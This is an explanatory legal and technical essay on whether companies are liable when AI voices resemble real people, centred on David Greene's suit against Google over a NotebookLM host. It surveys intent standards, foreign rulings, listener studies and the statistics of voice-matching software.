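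### Equity in Britain

English law doesn't recognise a right of publicity, so British performers rely on a mixture of contract, data protection law and passing off, which resembles false endorsement. A gap in the agreements of Equity, the British performers' union, therefore leaves an actor more exposed than a similar gap would in California.

At the start of 2026, Equity was still seeking AI terms from Pact, the association of British film and television producers. In an indicative ballot in December 2025, more than 99% of those voting said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure better protection. The vote did not authorise industrial action, which requires a formal ballot under British law.

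Equity had also threatened to organise requests under data protection law, which lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them. Unlike collective bargaining, this tactic works on companies that haven't signed a union agreement, because the law requires them to answer. It could help an actor whose recordings a developer used without permission. If an AI voice resembled an actor's by chance, an honest developer would reply that it had no recordings of the actor, which would help to explain the resemblance but give the actor no claim.

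### Companies that sign nothing

A union contract binds only the developers that sign it. OpenAI's casting call for ChatGPT's voices asked for nonunion actors, so the actress behind the Sky voice had to rely on whatever terms her own agent could negotiate. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage's surviving claims over Lovo's clones of their voices rest on New York law rather than a union contract. Much of the recorded speech that developers could train on comes from people who also have no union contract to rely on, such as podcasters, local broadcasters and narrators who work for small publishers.

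SAG-AFTRA represents broadcasters at NPR, but a contract with NPR could not bind Google in David Greene's dispute over NotebookLM.

The union has some power over companies that haven't signed. Its rules forbid members to license their replicas for work outside its contracts, so a company that wants a member's voice has to sign. SAG-AFTRA (2025) reported that more than 195 games signed its interim or independent agreements during the game strike, even though the largest companies were still refusing its AI terms. That is good evidence that smaller developers will accept union terms to get union actors, but it doesn't show that companies which avoid union actors pay similar rates. OpenAI says it pays above top market rates, which suggests that prevailing rates have some influence on nonunion work. However, one company's description of its own pay is weak evidence, and a firm can always hire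 someone cheaper.

There is better evidence that contracts serve as models for legislation. The 2023 film agreement required a "reasonably specific description" of how a studio would use a replica. California's AB 2602 adopted the same phrase in 2024, New York followed, and the game agreement used it in 2025. New York's definition of a synthetic performer also resembles the one in the film agreement. These laws now give some nonunion performers a version of what the union bargained for.

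Legislators have mostly borrowed the contracts' rules on consent. These help a performer who is negotiating with a company, but a narrator may find her voice in the product of a company she never negotiated with. A law based on the advertising contracts' ban on training without consent would be more useful to her, because it would apply before a model could memorise her voice. To enforce it, she would still need to find out whose recordings the developer had used.

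## Whether liability depends on intent or knowledge

A narrator who has no contract with the company using her voice must rely on rights that bind everyone. Some American rules protect her only from deliberate copying, so she has no claim over an accidental match, however exact. Others apply regardless of what the company knew, so it may owe her money for a resemblance it had no practical way of discovering. David Greene's suit against Google over the NotebookLM voice may force a California court to choose between these rules, although Greene alleges that the copying was deliberate.

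### What a defendant must have known

A company that uses someone's identity without permission may have mistakenly believed that the person agreed, or may not have realised that it was using anyone's identity. Courts have considered the first mistake much more often than the second, which occurs when a company's AI voice accidentally resembles a real person's.

The *Midler* rule applies to a company that "deliberately" imitates a voice. Older California decisions are stricter. In *Fairfield v. American Photocopy Equipment Co.* (1955), a manufacturer advertised a lawyer as a satisfied user of its copying machine, although he had returned it. A state appeals court did not excuse the company's mistake. In Clint Eastwood's suit against the *National Enquirer*, another appeals court cited *Fairfield* in 1983 to contrast the common law, under which a mistake is no defence, with section 3344, which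 requires knowledge. These cases probably explain why Judge Kozinski was so sure that unintentional appropriation could violate the common law, although the manufacturer in *Fairfield* knew whom it was naming.

*Kerby v. Hal Roach Studios* (1942) is closer to the case of an AI voice that resembles a real person's by accident. To promote a comedy about a ghost called Marion Kerby, the studio sent a thousand men in Los Angeles a flirtatious letter signed with the character's name, asking them to meet her outside a cinema. An actress named Marion Kerby lived in the city and received telephone calls and a visitor. The studio had not meant to refer to her, but the appeals court held that this did not excuse it.

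A narrator could cite *Kerby* against a developer that had never heard of the narrator. The developer would reply that the case concerned a woman's privacy, not the commercial value of her identity. It could add that the studio would have found Marion Kerby by checking the telephone directory, while a developer has no published directory of voices to check. The second reply is stronger because it explains why the studio deserved to lose and a developer might not.

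Section 3344 applies to anyone who "knowingly uses another's name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness", as Boies Schiller Flexner quote it in one of Greene's motions. The natural reading is that a developer must know the voice is another person's. A developer always knows that it is using a voice, so "knowingly" would otherwise exclude hardly anyone. On that reading, an accidental match does not violate the statute, at least until the developer learns of it.

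New York's statute is stricter on its face. Section 51 of the Civil Rights Law lets people sue over the use of their voice for advertising or trade without their written consent. They can obtain an order to stop the use and damages for any injury, whatever the user knew. The jury may add exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, only if the use was knowing.

The judge in *Lehrman v. Lovo* let two voice actors sue under sections 50 and 51 over AI versions of their voices. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) explains that Lovo argued these sections did not cover replicas of living people, relying mainly on a recent amendment that protects digital replicas of the dead. The judge disagreed. But Lovo had the actors' recordings and knew whose they were, so the case did not test whether a developer is liable when it does not know whose voice it is copying.

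A developer whose AI voice matched someone's by accident would argue that it never used her voice. New York courts have held that a novelist who happens to give a character a real person's name has not used that person's name. They have been tougher on look-alikes. In 1984 a New York judge barred Christian Dior from running an advertisement showing a secretary who resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, even though the secretary had posed willingly and the face was her own. But its makers had gone to an agency for celebrity look-alikes. So although section 51 allows damages without proof of knowledge, a judge may still consider intent when deciding whether the defendant used the plaintiff's identity.

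Section 46 of the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, a 1995 summary of American law that courts often cite but need not follow, makes a person liable for appropriating the commercial value of someone's identity by using it for trade without consent. The official comments do not require an intent to infringe, but they list the defendant's intent among the evidence that a use identifies the plaintiff, along with the plaintiff's fame and surveys of the audience.

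It seems sensible to treat intent as good evidence that two voices match, because a company that tries to sound like someone has probably succeeded. A lack of intent is much weaker evidence against a match, because an accidental resemblance can be just as close as a deliberate one.

### David Greene's complaint

Google added Audio Overviews to NotebookLM in September 2024. The feature turns a user's documents into a conversation between a male and a female AI host. That fall, a former colleague emailed Greene to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026). Greene had co-hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* from 2012 to 2020, when it had about 13 million listeners. He listened to the male host and was "completely freaked out".

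Other people in radio heard the same thing. Mike Pesca, a podcaster who used to work with Greene, recognised him immediately and assumed Google had paid him. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, wrote in October 2024 that one voice sounded eerily like Greene's. Two months later, Spotify used the same two hosts in personalised podcasts about each subscriber's year of listening.

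Greene sued in Santa Clara County on January 23, 2026. In his *Complaint* (2026), he brings claims under section 3344, the common-law right of publicity, California's unfair competition statute and the law of unjust enrichment, which makes people give up gains they have no right to keep. He calls the copying "intentional and knowing" and says it "cannot be coincidental or accidental".

His reasons are mostly inferences. He says that Google had access to decades of his broadcasts, and that the host has mannerisms it could have acquired only if his recordings were in the training data. He points out that media personalities normally charge for their voices, and that the AI company Speechify licensed those of Gwyneth Paltrow and Snoop Dogg. He also alleges that Google chose his voice as the default from several options because podcast listeners would find it familiar. A forensic company he consulted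 concluded that Google had trained its model on his voice.

These arguments are weak evidence of intent. Access to Greene's broadcasts shows that Google could have copied him. The mannerisms include saying "uh" and "like", which a model could learn from almost any unscripted podcast. Speechify's licences suggest that Google knew a famous voice was worth paying for, but not that it knew this voice was Greene's. Even proof that his broadcasts were in the training data would not prove intent, because a company can train on thousands of speakers without aiming to reproduce any of them.

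Greene also alleges that Google built no filter to stop its product from imitating him. If true, that might show carelessness rather than deliberate copying or knowledge. Neither the *Midler* rule nor section 3344 refers to carelessness, so the allegation may not help his publicity claims much unless a court broadens the law.

Greene has much weaker evidence of intent or knowledge than the plaintiffs in the older cases had. Ford's agency asked Midler to sing before it hired an imitator, and Frito-Lay's agency warned its client about the man who sounded like Waits. Greene says that Google never approached him, so he can't point to a refused offer, as Johansson could with OpenAI, to suggest that the imitation was deliberate.

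He alleges that Google deliberately made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used", and in the common-law claim he also alleges that the appropriation was intentional. He does not clearly plead an accidental match as an alternative. The unjust enrichment claim leaves more room for an accident, because it rests on what Google gained and whether it would be unjust for Google to keep it.

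### Google's paid actor

Google spokesman José Castañeda told reporters that the allegations were baseless and that the male voice "is based on a paid professional actor Google hired". If that account is complete, Google's position resembles OpenAI's in the dispute over its Sky voice.

Greene's lawyers argue in *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Reply in Support of Motion to Remand* (2026) that it does not matter whether Google hired a sound-alike, because the product imitates Greene either way. They also say that hiring an actor makes this "an open-and-shut Midler identity case". The second argument is wrong unless Google chose or directed the actor to sound like Greene, as Ford's agency directed Ula Hedwig to sound like Midler.

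A voice "based on" an actor may also draw on other speakers. Greene alleges that NotebookLM's speech derives from AudioLM, a Google model that learns from recordings without transcripts. If so, Google may have trained a general model on many speakers before fitting it to the actor's voice. The host could then have the actor's timbre but take some of its delivery from other people. Comparing the host with the actor's ordinary speech would help. If the host sounds more like Greene than like the actor, Google's account is incomplete.

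If a casting brief described a relaxed public-radio host, that would suggest Google wanted a style rather than a particular person's voice. If the brief named Greene, or a director played his programmes to the actor, the case would be very similar to Midler's. Greene's lawyers have sought early discovery (the exchange of evidence between the parties) on whether Google designed the product to sound like him.

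Outside lawyers disagree somewhat about what Greene needs to show. In *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026), a podcast from the California law firm Weintraub Tobin, two of the firm's partners treat Google's training data and "knowing use" as key to the case. In the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann says that Greene does not necessarily have to prove that Google trained on his voice, and cites Midler's victory over Ford. Both views can be right, because training data is one way to show what Google knew and a revealing casting email would be another.

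Another innocent explanation does not depend on the actor. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said that Greene might lose if jurors decided that the host has an "archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery" learned from a large data set. Some users thought the host sounded like other people, including the technology podcaster Leo Laporte and the hosts of *Armchair Expert*. This makes it less likely that Google was trying to imitate Greene, but it doesn't rule it out, because listeners' guesses about who Sky sounded like also varied.

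### Outputs and inputs in federal court

Google (2026) moved the case to federal court on March 2, a month after Greene served it with the complaint. A defendant can do this when a case in substance arises under federal law. In its notice of removal, Google argued that Greene's did because all four claims concerned the copying and use of his recordings, which made them copyright claims under other names. Google quoted his allegations that it had "downloaded" his voice and built a competing product from his works.

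Greene wanted the case returned to state court. His lawyers said they had offered to sign an agreement that he was making no copyright claim, and that Google had not accepted. They said he had described the training only to show how Google came to imitate him.

Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back on July 23, 2026, without hearing oral argument. He wrote that Google had concentrated on what went into the AI system, but Greene's claims were "fundamentally about the program's outputs". Each claim rested on the use of Greene's voice or identity, and copying was only how Google had allegedly taken it.

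Google had relied on a sentence in the *Laws* decision, under which copyright law displaces a voice claim if a copyrighted medium contains the entire vocal performance at issue. Breyer answered that a recording can contain an entire performance but not a person's entire voice, which could say anything else. He contrasted *Laws*, where the singer complained about a sample of one song, with Greene's complaint about a host that can read out any document a user uploads.

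Breyer's order leaves Google some protection. He said in a footnote that copyright law would displace the unfair competition claim to the extent that Greene objected to the copying itself. He also had to resolve any doubt in favour of sending the case back, because federal courts presume they lack jurisdiction over a case like this until the defendant shows otherwise.

The distinction between inputs and outputs helps a plaintiff who was matched by accident, at least on copyright, because she can complain about how the product sounds without knowing how the developer made it. But it doesn't remove the problem of intent. The output can show that a voice resembles Greene's, but the evidence of whether the resemblance was intentional is largely in the inputs: the recordings, the casting and the choices made during training. Greene won in federal court by playing down the inputs, but he will probably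 have to return to them to prove that Google acted knowingly.

### The state court's ruling

Google next asked the state court to dismiss the claims, but Coats reported on October 29 that the judge had overruled this demurrer, so Google must answer them. A judge ruling on a demurrer assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Greene had alleged deliberate copying, so the judge could let the case continue without deciding whether an accidental match would be enough.

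Neither ruling decides whether Google is liable. Breyer also had a motion to dismiss before him, but he did not rule on it because he concluded that the case belonged elsewhere. No court has yet found that the host's voice is Greene's, that Google intended the resemblance, or that Google's account of the actor is true.

Intent will also affect how much Greene could recover. He wants statutory damages for every podcast generated in the voice. At $750 each under section 3344, a million podcasts would come to $750 million. He is unlikely to get that, because in *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008) a California appeals court allowed a man only a single payment of $750, although a company had issued 14,060 certificates in his name without his consent. The statute's larger remedy is the profits from the use, which Greene can claim only if the use was knowing. If he succeeds only on a common-law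 theory that does not require intent, he may recover only the losses he can prove, such as licensing deals that fell through.

### Tokyo, Berlin and Beijing

Courts in other countries have recently protected voices from AI imitation, and they differ on the importance of a defendant's state of mind.

Japan has no statute on the subject, and its Supreme Court recognised publicity rights in names and portraits only in 2012. The Tokyo District Court extended the principle to voices on September 30, 2026. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), drawing on reports by the Associated Press and Music Business Worldwide, reports that the anime voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued TikTok's operator over more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. He lost because the videos were already gone, and the court did not decide whether anyone had infringed his rights. But it said that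 using a voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can be unlawful.

Under the test Japan's Supreme Court set in 2012, liability depends on whether the defendant's purpose was solely to exploit a person's power to attract customers. A company that did not know whom its voice resembled could hardly have had that purpose. The Tokyo Ticker describes the emerging test differently, as whether people recognise the person and whether the user profits from that recognition. Under that test, intent would matter little. Japanese courts have not yet said how the 2012 test applies to a voice nobody meant to copy, and Tsuda's case could not have settled the question because someone had cloned his voice on purpose.

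A Berlin court had gone further towards liability without fault in August 2025. Manfred Lehmann, who has long dubbed Bruce Willis into German, sued a YouTuber who had used an AI voice similar to his in two videos that also promoted an online shop. The YouTuber said he had bought the voice lawfully from a software supplier. The court ordered him to pay €4,000, its estimate of the price of a licence for both videos. It awarded the money for unjust enrichment, which does not require fault under German law.

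Under that approach, a developer that profited from an accidental match could owe a licence fee without having done anything blameworthy. However, the YouTuber had chosen a voice that many viewers would recognise, and the court did not have to consider a company that did not know whom its voice resembled. The fee was also modest, as expected of a remedy that returns a benefit rather than punishing anyone. Greene's unjust enrichment claim rests on a similar idea, but California judges need not treat it the same way.

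In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court awarded damages only against the defendants it found at fault for an AI copy of a voice actress's voice. The actress, surnamed Yin, had recorded audio for a media company, which passed it to a software company. The software company made a text-to-speech voice from the recordings, and other businesses sold or used it. The court held that owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to license an AI version of her voice. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan, but awarded no damages against businesses that had only distributed or used the voice, because they were not at fault.

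Chinese law generally requires fault for damages but not for an order to stop an infringement. This division is attractive when an AI voice matches a real person's by accident, because the person could have the voice withdrawn without proving what the company knew, and an innocent company would not owe damages for past use. The match in the Beijing case was not accidental, since the software company had built the voice from Yin's recordings.

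### Liability from the moment of notice

A middle position would excuse an accidental match until the developer had good evidence of it and a reasonable time to respond. If the developer then kept using the voice, it would be liable for that later use as if it had chosen the resemblance.

California courts could probably reach this result without new legislation. A company that keeps using a voice after learning whose voice it resembles is arguably using it "knowingly" under section 3344. It is harder to argue that the company is deliberately imitating anyone, since it may keep the voice only because changing it is a nuisance. But *Midler* did not rule out other claims, and the older California cases do not require intent.

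| Rule | Accidental match before any complaint | Same voice after good evidence of a match |
|---|---|---|
| *Midler*, read strictly | No liability | Only if keeping the voice counts as deliberate imitation |
| Section 3344 | No liability, because the use is not knowing | Probably liable, if the voice counts as the plaintiff's |
| New York's section 51 | Liable for actual injury, if a coincidence counts as a use | The same, with exemplary damages possible |
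| Liability from notice | No liability | Liable after a reasonable time to respond |

Complaints can be mistaken, so a company that considers the evidence and still disagrees could keep using the voice and accept the risk that a jury will side with the complainant. Companies face the same kind of risk with any serious legal claim.

A more troubling objection is that the rule could reward ignorance, because a developer that never compares its voices with anyone's won't learn of a resemblance until someone complains. The rule should therefore treat the developer as already on notice of whatever a routine check would have revealed. For a default voice, that would include a close match with a speaker in the labelled training data or with a very well-known person, but not with an obscure narrator whose recordings the developer never had.

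The person imitated also loses any payment for the period before notice, which may be when the voice was most valuable. Greene's complaint does not describe any demand to Google before he sued. If he made none, liability under a strict version of the rule would start when the complaint was served on February 2, 2026, almost 17 months after Audio Overviews appeared. Greene could recover nothing for the launch or for Spotify's use of the voice unless he proved that Google knew of the resemblance earlier or imitated him deliberately.

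That result is tolerable because sending a letter takes very little effort. Greene knew about the voice in the fall of 2024. If he had written to Google then, the company might have had to act before Spotify's podcasts came out in December. A person who does not discover the imitation for years has a stronger objection to the rule. If the developer had clearly profited from the resemblance, a court could soften the rule for her by awarding a reasonable licence fee for the earlier period, as in Berlin.

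Greene could also point to the Poynter review, which named him in October 2024. One review should not normally be enough to put Google on notice. Reviewers and users compare AI voices to many people, and a company that had to investigate every remark would have had to investigate the comparison to Laporte as well. But if Google's staff read the review, or noticed that many users were naming Greene, and decided not to look into it, a court could fairly treat that as knowledge.

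Once served, Google would have had users' posts, paired audio samples and the forensic company's findings from Greene to examine, which is more evidence than most people could assemble. It would have needed to find the casting brief and the actor's original recordings, ask those who directed the sessions whom they had in mind, check whether Greene's broadcasts were in the training data, and play the voices to listeners with no stake in the answer.

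Google's obligations would depend on what it found. If the host reproduced the actor's natural voice and nobody had been trying to imitate Greene, Google could keep it, for the same reason that OpenAI could have kept Sky. It would have to avoid trading on the resemblance, and could reasonably tell users that the host was not Greene. If the model had made the voice less like the actor's and more like Greene's, Google should have adjusted or replaced it, because the actor has no claim to a voice that isn't his. If someone had chosen the voice because it sounded like Greene, the excuse for accidents would never have applied, and Google would owe him for the whole period.

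NotebookLM generates each conversation afresh, so Google could fairly easily replace the host's voice in all later ones. Google could not do much about podcasts that users had already downloaded.

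## How similar is too similar, and how similarity can be proved

Companies that must act once they have good evidence of a match need to know what counts as good evidence, and so do juries. Oremus, in *He spent decades perfecting his voice. Now he says Google stole it*, reports that the law professor James Grimmelmann expects courts will have to decide how closely an AI voice must resemble the real one. The existing rules depend on what people hear. *Midler* protects a voice that the public knows, and Tennessee's statute covers one that is "readily identifiable". Software can measure how similar two voices are, but neither rule sets a score that counts as a match.

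### Listeners who recognise a voice

The simplest evidence of similarity is that people heard the voice and thought of the plaintiff. Several of David Greene's former colleagues thought of him, without prompting, when they heard a NotebookLM host. This is strong evidence because people recognise familiar voices better than strangers' voices. But only those who noticed a resemblance had reason to write to him, and nobody knows how many longtime listeners heard the same host and thought of someone else or no one.

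*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. For each judgment, a listener heard two clips and answered whether the same person was speaking in both. When the speakers were different people, they shared the same sex, age bracket and broad accent group, so the test resembles a dispute over a sound-alike.

| What listeners compared with a real recording of a speaker | Share who answered "same" |
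|---|---|
| Another recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| An AI clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A recording of a different speaker | 26% |
| An AI clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Listeners made mistakes in both directions. Groups did better than individuals, but the majority was still wrong on 11.5 percent of the pairs of different real speakers, even though about 39 people judged each pair, more than three times as many as sit on a jury. A juror who has never heard Greene on the radio would have much the same task, so playing two clips side by side in court is weaker evidence than it seems.

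The listeners also tried to name the first speaker from a list of four. They picked the right name in only 22 percent of trials, and some of those answers were probably guesses. The researchers chose the speakers for their range of accents, so listeners might name film stars correctly more often. Still, a famous plaintiff can't assume that the public knows her voice.

Tang and Groh also mixed the cloned voices of two speakers in different proportions. When a speaker contributed a tenth of the mixture or less, 24 percent of answers matched it to that speaker, about the same rate at which answers matched the voices of two different people. The figure was 37 percent for a roughly equal mixture and 55 percent for the speaker's clone alone. Recognition fades gradually as a speaker's share falls, so there is no obvious point at which the blend stops sounding like that speaker. A developer who averages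 two actors' voices makes each less recognisable, but some people may still hear one of them.

Telling whether a voice is artificial is a different task from telling whose it is. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners matched clones to the right speaker about 80 percent of the time but told AI voices from human ones only about 60 percent. The 80 percent is well above Tang and Groh's 59 percent, perhaps because the teams used different cloning systems and recordings. Knowing the speaker may not help people spot a fake. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37 percent of cases. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants who heard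 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls scored below chance.

These results help a singer whose cloned voice is used in an advertisement, because listeners may well believe that she recorded it. They help Greene less, because NotebookLM users know that its hosts are artificial.

A survey can measure what proportion of listeners associate an AI voice with a particular person, which anecdotes cannot. The researcher would play the voice to a sample of likely users and ask whether it reminds them of anyone in particular, because asking "Is this David Greene?" would suggest the answer. A second group would hear a control voice with a similar manner but a different timbre. If 30 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second named Greene, the 18-point difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of the voice itself. The public-radio manner, which anyone may imitate under *Waits*, could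 explain the other 12 points.

This kind of survey comes closest to measuring what publicity law protects. It works less well for an obscure narrator, because almost nobody in a general sample would know her. She could survey her own listeners instead, but a court would then have to decide whether recognition by such a small group is enough.

### What phonetic experts can show

Phoneticians compare recordings by ear and by measuring features such as pitch, rhythm and the resonances of vowels. Some early practitioners greatly overstated what such comparisons could prove. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that Lawrence Kersta reported in 1962 that people could identify speakers from spectrograms (pictures of sound) with 99.65 percent accuracy. Several courts admitted these "voiceprints" as evidence. In 1979 the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory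 body, concluded that researchers had not adequately supported the method's assumptions. A person's voice changes with mood, health, age and audience, and different people's voices can have similar features.

Yang and colleagues recommend that experts compare two explanations of the evidence by estimating a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speaker)

A likelihood ratio of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times more probable if the same person speaks in both recordings than if someone else from the relevant population speaks in one of them. The ratio depends on how closely the features match and how unusual they are. A shared rare speech habit therefore raises it more than an average pitch that many men have. The probability that the same person spoke also depends on the other evidence in the case, so the ratio alone does not give that probability.

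This method needs adapting for an AI voice. Nobody claims that Greene spoke the NotebookLM host's words, so the useful comparison is between a voice built from his recordings and one built from other people's. To calculate that ratio, an expert would have to know how closely the voices from a model like Google's tend to resemble people in its training data, and how often they resemble people who aren't in it. Google could test this, but Greene probably couldn't without access to its systems.

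Some researchers argue that every voice is unique, which would make a close match much stronger evidence. In *Human Voice is Unique*, Singh and Raj (2025) list 44 measurable features, divide each into q levels, and count q⁴⁴ possible voices. Two levels per feature give about 17.6 trillion. If people were spread evenly across these combinations, the chance that anyone among 10 billion others shared a given person's combination would be about 1 in 1,760. With enough levels per feature, the chance falls below one in a septillion.

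The calculation isn't convincing as a guide to real voices. It treats the 44 features as statistically independent, yet they include both vocal tract length and the resonance spacing that researchers use to estimate it. Dividing the features into finer levels would also put two recordings of the same person into different categories. Listeners can easily confuse two voices that an instrument can tell apart.

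### How software computes a similarity score

Automatic comparison turns each recording into a speaker embedding. For two embeddings a and b, the usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the arrows' lengths. Dividing by it means that only the arrows' directions affect the score, which can range from −1 to 1. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings are longer. TitaNet, a speaker recognition model from NVIDIA, uses 192 numbers, and a model from the WeSpeaker toolkit uses 256.

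In Tang and Groh's tests, a model called x-vector gave the pairs of recordings an average similarity score of about 0.95, although listeners answered "same" only 40 percent of the time. A score of 0.6 from that model would suggest very different voices, not a 60 percent chance that the same person made both recordings.

To convert a score c into a probability, researchers take many pairs for which they know the answer and fit a curve, commonly

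p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

They choose the α and β that make the curve's predictions best match those pairs. The probability is reliable only for recordings like those in the test and a similar mix of matching and non-matching pairs. If half the test pairs were same-speaker pairs, the curve will greatly overstate the probability of a match in a search through thousands of strangers.

Similarity scores can also differ from what people hear. The best of the 11 models that Tang and Groh tested matched the majority of listeners on 79 percent of pairs, more than most individual listeners did. But when the researchers predicted listeners' answers from the scores, using a relationship fitted to real recordings, the predictions were too high for synthetic voices with high scores. So a high score for an AI voice may overstate how much people would notice the resemblance. Nearly all of the synthetic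 voices came from one company's system, so the effect may be smaller or larger with other systems.

### The analysis in Greene's complaint

The complaint in *David L. Greene v. Google LLC, and Alphabet Inc* (2026) relies on an unnamed company that searches the internet for deepfakes. The company compared the NotebookLM host with Greene's broadcasts and reported 53 to 60 percent confidence that Google had used his voice for training. The scale runs from −100 to 100 percent, and the company considers anything above 50 "relatively high".

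An exhibit to the complaint shows where these percentages came from. A WeSpeaker model gave a similarity score of 0.61, TitaNet 0.60, a third model 0.56 and a model from the SpeechBrain toolkit 0.53. The company seems to have multiplied these cosine scores by 100 and called the result confidence. The scores measure how similar two voices are. They are not probabilities, and they don't show whether Google trained on one of the voices.

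The scores are still evidence of a resemblance, because the host seems to sound more like Greene than like four other men who work for NPR. The company also compared the host with those men, and the highest score was 0.35. Tang and Groh found the WeSpeaker model and TitaNet accurate, with equal error rates of 1.5 and 1.6 percent on real recordings and 3.5 and 3.0 percent on clones.

Four people are far too few to show how rare such a resemblance is. If 1 in 100 male broadcasters scored as high as Greene, a random group of four would still have a 96 percent chance of including none of them. The company should have tested hundreds of broadcasters, including Leo Laporte, whom some users thought the host sounded like. It should also have compared Greene's recordings with one another to show how high his voice scores against itself.

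Greene's lawyers describe the control scores, including the 0.35, as showing "little to no similarity", so Oremus sets the threshold too low in writing that a score above zero means the voices are similar.

Even a perfect similarity score could not show that Google trained on Greene's recordings. The hired actor may naturally sound like him, or the model may have combined features of several other people's voices. As Yang and colleagues point out, a close match can show that two recordings share a speaker's features, but not how the features got there. A low score would not clear Google either, since a model trained on someone's broadcasts can produce a voice nothing like theirs. Better evidence would be Google's data records, or a clip in which the host repeats a passage from one of Greene's programmes. Coats reported that Google has to answer the complaint, so Greene's lawyers can now press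 for the records.

### The acoustic study of Sky

In May 2024, at NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University compared ChatGPT's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98 percent of the others. Several AI models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even more similar. Sky was more expressive and slightly higher in pitch than Johansson, whose voice was a little breathier. The researchers estimated that a throat, mouth and nasal passages of the same length would produce both voices. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

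The 98 percent is a ranking, not the chance that Sky was Johansson. For any voice, about 12 of 600 actresses will be in the closest 2 percent, even if none of them sounds much like it. Johansson's rank does support the listeners who complained, because they had named her before anyone ran the test, and she could easily have ranked 300th. But the results for Hathaway and Russell suggest that Sky had a fairly common type of voice.

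Another expert found no match between Johansson's real voice and Sky, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024). Both findings can be true, because a voice can remind many people of Johansson without coming from her. The second finding would help OpenAI against an accusation of cloning, but much less against a claim like Bette Midler's, because everyone in that case agreed that another woman was singing.

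### How many matches chance produces

Suppose a developer generates a wholly invented voice and compares it with recordings of 10,000 well-known people. The number of accidental matches depends on the false match rate, f, which is the share of comparisons between different speakers that the software wrongly reports as the same speaker. With N people, the expected number of matches is N × f. If the comparisons are independent of one another, the chance of at least one match is

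P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The table applies these formulas to three rates. The first is roughly the rate the best models in Tang and Groh's study achieved on real recordings, with a cutoff that balanced false matches against missed ones.

| False match rate | Expected matches among 10,000 people | Chance of at least one | Expected matches among 340 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in 100 | 150 | Practically 100% | 5.1 million |
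| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 340,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | About 10% | 3,400 |

The table makes the simplifying assumption that matches are independent. Many people have fairly average voices, so an invented voice that matches one of them will probably match others, while an unusual voice may match nobody. The expected numbers of matches are still correct as long as f is the right average for the people being compared, but if matches cluster in this way, the chance of at least one is lower than the table shows.

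The same arithmetic can mislead a jury. Suppose a company has secretly cloned the voice of one of the 10,000 people, and the software never misses a true match. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a search would return the victim and about ten others, so each match would have only about a 1 in 11 chance of being the person the company cloned. A juror who heard that the software makes one mistake in a thousand comparisons might put the chance at 99.9 percent. If the false match rate were 1 in 100,000, a match would have about a 10 in 11 chance of being the victim.

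A software match is stronger evidence when listeners have already named one person, as they did with Greene and Johansson, because the software then tests one candidate instead of 10,000. But the match is not fully independent of the listeners' judgment, since both may reflect the same ordinary feature, such as a low, warm voice.

When voice-matching software mistakes an invented voice for a narrator's, it is wrong only about who made the recording. Her listeners may confuse the two voices too, and she may have a real complaint even though nobody copied her.

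### Screening a voice before release

A developer could look for such resemblances before releasing a voice. It would generate several minutes of speech, use software to compare it with a reference set of real people's voices, and play the closest matches to listeners who know those people's voices. Listeners are needed because software flags some voices that people can easily tell apart. The software will also miss some resemblances that people hear, so a voice that passes the check may still sound like a real person.

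Screening invented voices with software alone could be impractical. If a developer rejected every voice that matched anyone in a reference set of 10,000 people, and the comparisons were independent, only about 1 voice in 22,000 would pass at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about nine in ten would pass. The developer can reduce false matches by requiring a higher similarity score, but will miss more real resemblances.

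The reference set should include the speakers in the training data, well-known people, and anyone who has complained about an earlier voice and supplied a sample.

Whether to include working narrators and voice actors in the screening is a harder choice. Few users would recognise them, but they could lose work to a product that reads aloud in a voice like theirs. Adding 10,000 of them would produce about ten more accidental matches at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, but only 0.1 at 1 in 100,000, so with accurate software there is little technical reason to leave them out. Screening against the whole population makes no sense, because even the lower rate would produce thousands of accidental matches.

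Screening also creates evidence, because a developer that finds a close match and releases the voice anyway will struggle to argue that it didn't know about the resemblance.

Screening before release cannot catch a voice that drifts during a conversation. To detect the drift, a developer needs a continuous check like OpenAI's filter for GPT-4o, which requires no recordings of outsiders.

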